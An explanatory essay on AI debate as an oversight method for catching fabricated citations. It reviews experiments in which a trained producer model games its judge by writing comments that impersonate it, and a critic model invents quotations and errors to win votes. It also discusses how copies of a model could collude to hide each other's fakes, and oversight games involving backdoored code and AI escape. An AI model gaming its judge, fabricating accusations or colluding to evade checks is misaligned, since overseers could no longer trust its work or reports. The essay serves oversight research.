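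Judges are more likely to have a prior opinion about a new technology than about an obscure science-fiction story. Carro and colleagues prepared debates on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They designed the experiments so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated which of two statements was true, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

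Human judges chose the right statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Debate clearly helped, but judges who had read the debate were still wrong 42.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

AI judges began with much better answers and gained less from debate. In one set of experiments, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall was not statistically significant, but debate did not help that judge.

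According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed in a theoretical paper that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a varied jury might reduce the risk. When Carro and colleagues tested juries, combining several people's votes with unequal weights raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no jury method significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy. When similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer. The pattern reversed when the judges were more varied.

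*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, tested whether deliberate rhetorical strategies gave one side an advantage with human judges in debates with known right answers. A quote checker offers little protection against these strategies, since a debater can use them without inventing anything.

### Training models to win

Developers would like to use debate in training, where a model debates thousands of times and can learn what wins. They hope it will reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of giving better answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions. The researchers had the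 answer key but used it only for measurement.

In the basic version, a model called Alice wrote a solution, a judge voted eight times on whether it was correct, and her reward was the share of votes in favor. Her rewards kept rising after her accuracy had begun to fall. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, or the critic used in other versions of the experiment. Nearly a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and later almost all did. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

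In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised each solution before the judge voted and earned the share of votes that went against Alice. The impersonation did not become established. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers trained her directly on the answer key. The peak was only slightly higher with Bob than without him, but more importantly, her accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas without Bob it declined. This stability would be valuable to a developer with no answer key, who would not know when to stop training.

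This is the most direct evidence so far that an opponent can discourage a producer from making things up. But in early trials with no length limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him little room to explain a subtle error.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied mostly on bluffing. He routinely invented direct quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The judge could have checked his claims, because it had both the problem and Alice's solution.

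Giving Alice a reply made the weakened judge pay more attention to the mathematics, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched what she achieved with the stronger judge and no reply. She also used capital letters and accused Bob of dishonesty, which was not what the researchers had hoped for. The reply made no difference with the stronger judge, much as later rounds added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. A reply seems worth adding mainly when the critic makes things up and the judge will not check.

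### Why critics make false accusations

Bob's reward gave him a reason to invent flaws. If Alice's solution is right and Bob says so, he will probably earn nothing. If he invents an error and wins one of the judge's eight votes, he earns an eighth of the maximum reward, and he loses nothing if he wins none. A bug hunter who can file any number of reports without paying a deposit has a similar incentive.

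In some experiments, Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws. Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end he rarely did and behaved the same way as a version told to make the strongest case against Alice.

The researchers also instructed the models to mislead. Alice, the producer, was told to give wrong answers and did so at first, once writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". After more training, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems properly because right answers earned more reward. Bob, the critic, was told to push the weakened judge towards the wrong verdict. Bob invented arithmetic errors and continued to do so despite training.

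An obvious remedy is to reward the critic for being right. Kenton and colleagues tried this by using the answer key to train the critic, Bob, on a fixed set of Alice's solutions. Bob learned to classify the solutions accurately as right or wrong, but he improved slowly when he had to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too erratic to learn from. An opponent may therefore recognise a false claim and still fail to get the judge to reject it. This would be a serious problem for fabricated evidence, where recognising a fake is supposed to be enough to get it rejected.

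Kenton and colleagues describe similar experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026) that had a less favourable result. Training made the model that wrote the solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Wells and colleagues started with a version of Qwen3 that could already solve most of the problems, so they limited how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues think their own test is more realistic because it uses harder problems and stronger models. That is reasonable, but two similar experiments with opposite results on reward hacking are weak support for a training method.

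Untrained critics can also invent flaws. Elasky and colleagues cite McAleese and colleagues (2024), who found that AI critics help people find mistakes in AI-written code but sometimes hallucinate problems. In Elasky and colleagues' own experiments, the critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, especially in the puzzles. Those critics were free to agree with the solution and had not been trained with a reward for objecting. The contrast with Bob suggests that this reward matters a great deal, although the two projects used different models and tasks.

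### The missing experiment

None of these experiments let a debater forge a source that only the opponent could expose. The informal cat-or-dog game from 2018 partly fits, because the opponent could expose a lie about a pixel by revealing that pixel. Irving and colleagues found lying "extremely difficult" when the players knew how to play, but they left a formal test for later. In Khan and colleagues' debates without quotations, a liar could invent events, and the opponent could contradict them but not prove anything. Kenton and colleagues came closest to forged evidence with Bob's invented quotations, but the judge could have checked those without Alice's help.

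With a small change, the story experiments could test whether opponents stop looking for forged quotations when forgeries become rare, as the inspection game predicts. Researchers could show the judge every quotation without a label and let the opponent challenge any of them. The matching program would label only the challenged quotations, and whoever was wrong would lose points. It would also check the others in the background, so that the researchers could count the forgeries the opponent missed. They could then vary the number of forgeries, the penalty for missing one and the penalty for a false accusation.

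## What changes when the opponents are AI models

The lawyer in *Noland* used several AI systems to check his work, but his opening brief still contained 21 invented quotations. The tools he relied on included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, according to the court's opinion, which is reproduced in APTA's *Current AI ethics opinions and other authorities* (2025).

James Mixon, the managing attorney of the same appeal court, thinks the extra platforms made things worse. In a personal commentary, *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* (2025), he argues that each one saw properly formatted citations and had no way to detect fabrication. He may be right, but it is unclear whether any of the platforms tried to look up the cases. Four models that never open a source may be little better than one. When GPT-5 could search, it caught far more of the errors that Liu and colleagues had planted.

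### Shared blind spots

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of false citations. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they always make the same mistakes, both miss 20% and the second checker adds nothing. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. For two checkers with a 20% miss rate, it becomes

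share that both miss = 4% + 16% × correlation

The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. At 0.25, 8% of false citations get past both checkers, twice as many as if their errors were independent.

In practice, different models make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend across 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. It also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes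 resembled their own.

Choosing an opponent from another developer helps only slightly, if at all. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families using *probes*, small programs that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, and a less similar opponent is no improvement if it makes more mistakes, so a developer should test the pair it plans to use.

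A large panel doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, a task close to judging whether a source supports a claim. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 newer models and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of mathematics problems. That share was about twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict, although it rests on only 17 problems.

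Voting also discards some right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Some of those answers must have been lucky guesses, but the result is a reason to let a dissenting model show the judge its source instead of outvoting it.

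Checkers that work in different ways may share fewer blind spots. *Theoria* (2026) compares a system that examines solutions step by step with two AI judges that assess each solution as a whole. At least one of the three made an error on 15 problems, but all three failed on only two. Accepting a solution only if the step-by-step system and one of the judges agreed raised precision to 95–96%, but fewer than half of the solutions were then accepted.

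A developer can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models to judge a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, each must be wrong about one. For the drug report, the pair might be "the trial found more heart attacks" and "the trial did not find more heart attacks". But the method misses the error if both models confidently accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers don't contradict each other.

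Opposing lawyers can also share a blind spot. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026) concerns a fee dispute in which lawyers on both sides had used AI without checking its output. Judge Aycock found four invented cases in the city's briefs and two in its opponent's. The lawyers learned from her that their own filings contained fakes. All six invented cases were different, so the two sides' tools had not simply produced the same error, and both sides had filed citations that nobody had read.

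### What a model has to lose

Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and fined them between $1,000 and $3,500 each. She also barred the two who had used AI from appearing in her district for two years, the ABA Journal reports. The prospect of such penalties does not always make lawyers careful. Two months after the lawyers apologised at a hearing, one of them filed two documents with invented authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy case.

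A model has no fee or licence to lose, so the developer has to give it a stake through the training reward. Some rewards would encourage models to protect each other. Suppose two copies of a model each write a report containing one invented source, then review each other's report. An accepted report earns its writer 10 points, and exposing a fake earns the reviewer 2. Each copy then gets 10 points if both keep quiet, but only 2 if both expose the fakes.

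In a single round, each copy still does better by exposing the other's fake, since this earns it 2 points and doesn't affect its own report. But if the copies meet repeatedly, each can retaliate against the other for exposing its fakes. Two copies of the same model may also make the same choice without communicating, because they reason alike.

A zero-sum reward removes the benefit of mutual silence. Suppose an accepted fake moves 10 points from the reviewer to the writer, and an exposed fake moves 10 points the other way. Both copies finish with zero whether they expose each other's fakes or both keep quiet, and no agreement can make both better off. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the hope behind debate is that both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium.

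Other deductions from the score can restore a common interest. If a model loses a point for each check, two copies that agree not to check save a point each. A penalty for missed fabrications gives an opponent a reason to look, but once it has missed one, it and the producer both do better if nobody else finds the fake. The same could be true of an auditor who has approved false accounts.

A model may also pursue something other than its score. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge, but they left this possibility out of their experiments. When Kenton and colleagues trained two copies of a model to compete for a fixed number of votes, the critic attacked even correct solutions, which is the opposite problem. This result is mildly reassuring about zero-sum rewards, but it doesn't test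 for collusion, because neither copy could gain points by going easy on the other.

A more direct test would be to plant the same fake in two reports, one written by a copy of the opponent and one by an unrelated model. If the opponent exposed the fake less often in its copy's report, the developer would have reason to worry, though a shared blind spot could produce the same result.

Rivalry also has drawbacks, and some researchers would rather have models cooperate. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, told models to identify where they disagreed, examine the evidence, and either reach agreement or isolate the point still in dispute. Non-expert models judging the results were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. This looks promising for honest disagreements. It seems risky as the only defence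 against fabrication, because two models that both missed a fabrication, or both benefited from not reporting it, would also reach agreement.

### What logs and saved sources can prove

A developer can put the same model on both sides, so neither side is as outmatched as Lee Castleton was when he faced the Post Office without a lawyer. The developer can also easily repeat a check, but repetition reduces only random errors. If a model has an independent 20% chance of missing a misquotation on each check, it will miss that misquotation on all three of three checks 0.8% of the time, but if it always misses the same fifth of misquotations, it will still miss 20% of them after three checks.

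The larger advantage is probably better records. A research agent finds sources by calling tools, such as a search engine or a web browser. The software that runs these tools can log every call and what it returned. The log must come from that software, because a model could invent an account of its own search as easily as it could invent a paper.

A complete log can prove that the agent opened a particular page and that the page contained the words it quoted. A saved copy of the page protects the producer if the original later goes offline. The log can also reveal that the agent cited a paper it never opened, or that it left out twenty unfavourable studies its search returned. It can help enforce an opponent's duty to look as well, because it would show if the opponent had approved all 99 citations after opening only six papers.

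But an opponent can open a paper without comparing it with a claim, and could open all 99 just so the log records it. The log also can't show that a paper supports what the report says. Holland and colleagues point out that even when every claim is true, a debater still chooses which ones to present and how to frame them. And if a trial's investigators made up their measurements, the log will show that the agent opened the paper but not that the paper is fraudulent.

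### When the producer is more capable

Engels and colleagues estimated how an overseer's chances change as the overseen model becomes more capable. They rated models using Elo, a chess rating system in which a player with a 400-point advantage can expect to win about ten games in eleven. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general ability. They allowed for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next, whenever that would improve the overseer's chances.

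| Game | What the overseer must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so debate is less successful than it appears. Success generally fell further as the gap widened. The figures are extrapolated from straight lines fitted to the results of simple games, and the researchers had told the models to deceive, so the direction of the trend matters more than the exact figures.

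Some of the results are more encouraging. More capable judges did better in most of the debates, while more capable debaters won no more often, presumably because their opponents had improved too. In Backdoor Code, stronger models wrote more flaws that worked, but those flaws were no more likely to go unnoticed. If citations are similar, a more capable producer might make errors that are more convincing but not much harder to check. However, the programs in Backdoor Code were short, and the flaws were often obvious to humans.

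Michael and colleagues also found that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, but they caution that a better liar might find strategies their debaters never tried. Experiments by Elasky and colleagues suggest that the opponent probably also has to be better than the judge.

A weaker judge can also make false accusations. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. The judge overrated models weaker than itself and underrated stronger ones, whose right answers it marked wrong whenever its own were wrong. A judge that opens the cited paper should do better than one that relies on what it learned in training. Developers will still need some cases with known answers. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no statistical correction can cut the human-checked data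 required by more than half.

### Dividing the work on 99 citations

Software should check the drug report first. It can look up all 99 papers, save copies and match every quotation against the text, at almost no cost. But databases are incomplete. Suppose the software cannot find eight papers, of which three are invented and five are real but obscure. A failed lookup should not be treated as proof of fabrication, but it should require the producer to supply the paper or withdraw the citation. The three invented papers would then be withdrawn, leaving 96.

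The producer's duties can follow the Sixth Circuit's order in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, which required the lawyers to supply copies of the cited authorities, highlight whatever they had quoted, and say who wrote the briefs. The research agent should mark the passage behind each claim, and its developer should hand over the search log. The report would then have to omit some true claims based on confidential sources. Highlighting can also lead the opponent to miss a qualification on the next page, so the opponent needs the whole paper. For the few trials that matter most to the conclusion, someone should ask the investigators for patient records, or the report should state that nobody has checked them.

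The opponent should have to give a verdict on all 96 citations and identify the passage that settles each one. It should also search the log for important studies that the report omits. Suppose ten of the 96 citations misrepresent their papers, and the opponent misses 20% of these and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones. It will make eight correct objections and about four false ones. This requires 96 careful readings, plus the time spent on false objections. The main weakness is that the opponent misses two misrepresentations, and it would miss more if it tended to overlook the same errors as the producer.

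The producer can then concede or contest each objection. If it concedes six of the twelve, the judge has six disputes to settle. The overseer has time to look up ten papers, so four are left for random checks among the 84 unchallenged citations. Software should draw these four, because by then neither model gains if the judge finds another error.

If the judge decides the disputes correctly, this procedure removes eight of the ten misrepresentations. Ten random lookups without an opponent would find about one. The judge must still open the passage in each dispute, because some AI judges stop checking once a critic has given an opinion. Zhang and colleagues base acceptance only on passed checks, which limits how much a persuasive model can influence the result.

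The four random checks have only a 9% chance of finding either of the two remaining errors. Their main value is that they make a penalty for misses possible. The opponent's score could work like this:

| What happens | Opponent's points |
|---|---|
| The judge upholds an objection | +1 |
| The judge rejects an objection | −3 |
| A random check finds an error the opponent missed | −42 |
| The opponent accepts a sound citation | 0 |

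Each unchallenged citation has a 4 in 84 chance of a random check, so a miss loses the opponent 2 points on average. To maximize its score, the opponent should therefore object whenever a citation is more likely to be wrong than right. Without the penalty for misses, it should object only when it is more than 75% sure the citation is wrong. Cutting the penalty for a false accusation to 1 point would lower the threshold from 50% to 25%, and the judge would hear more bad objections.

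This scheme's large penalty would arise in only about one report in eleven, making it an erratic training signal. Planted errors would give a steadier signal. If software secretly added ten misrepresentations to the ten real ones, it could identify every planted error the opponent missed. A 4-point penalty for each one missed would have the same average effect as the 42-point penalty, because half of the false citations would be planted. The opponent would have ten more citations to read, and the software would have to make the planted errors realistic and remove them before anyone relied on the report.
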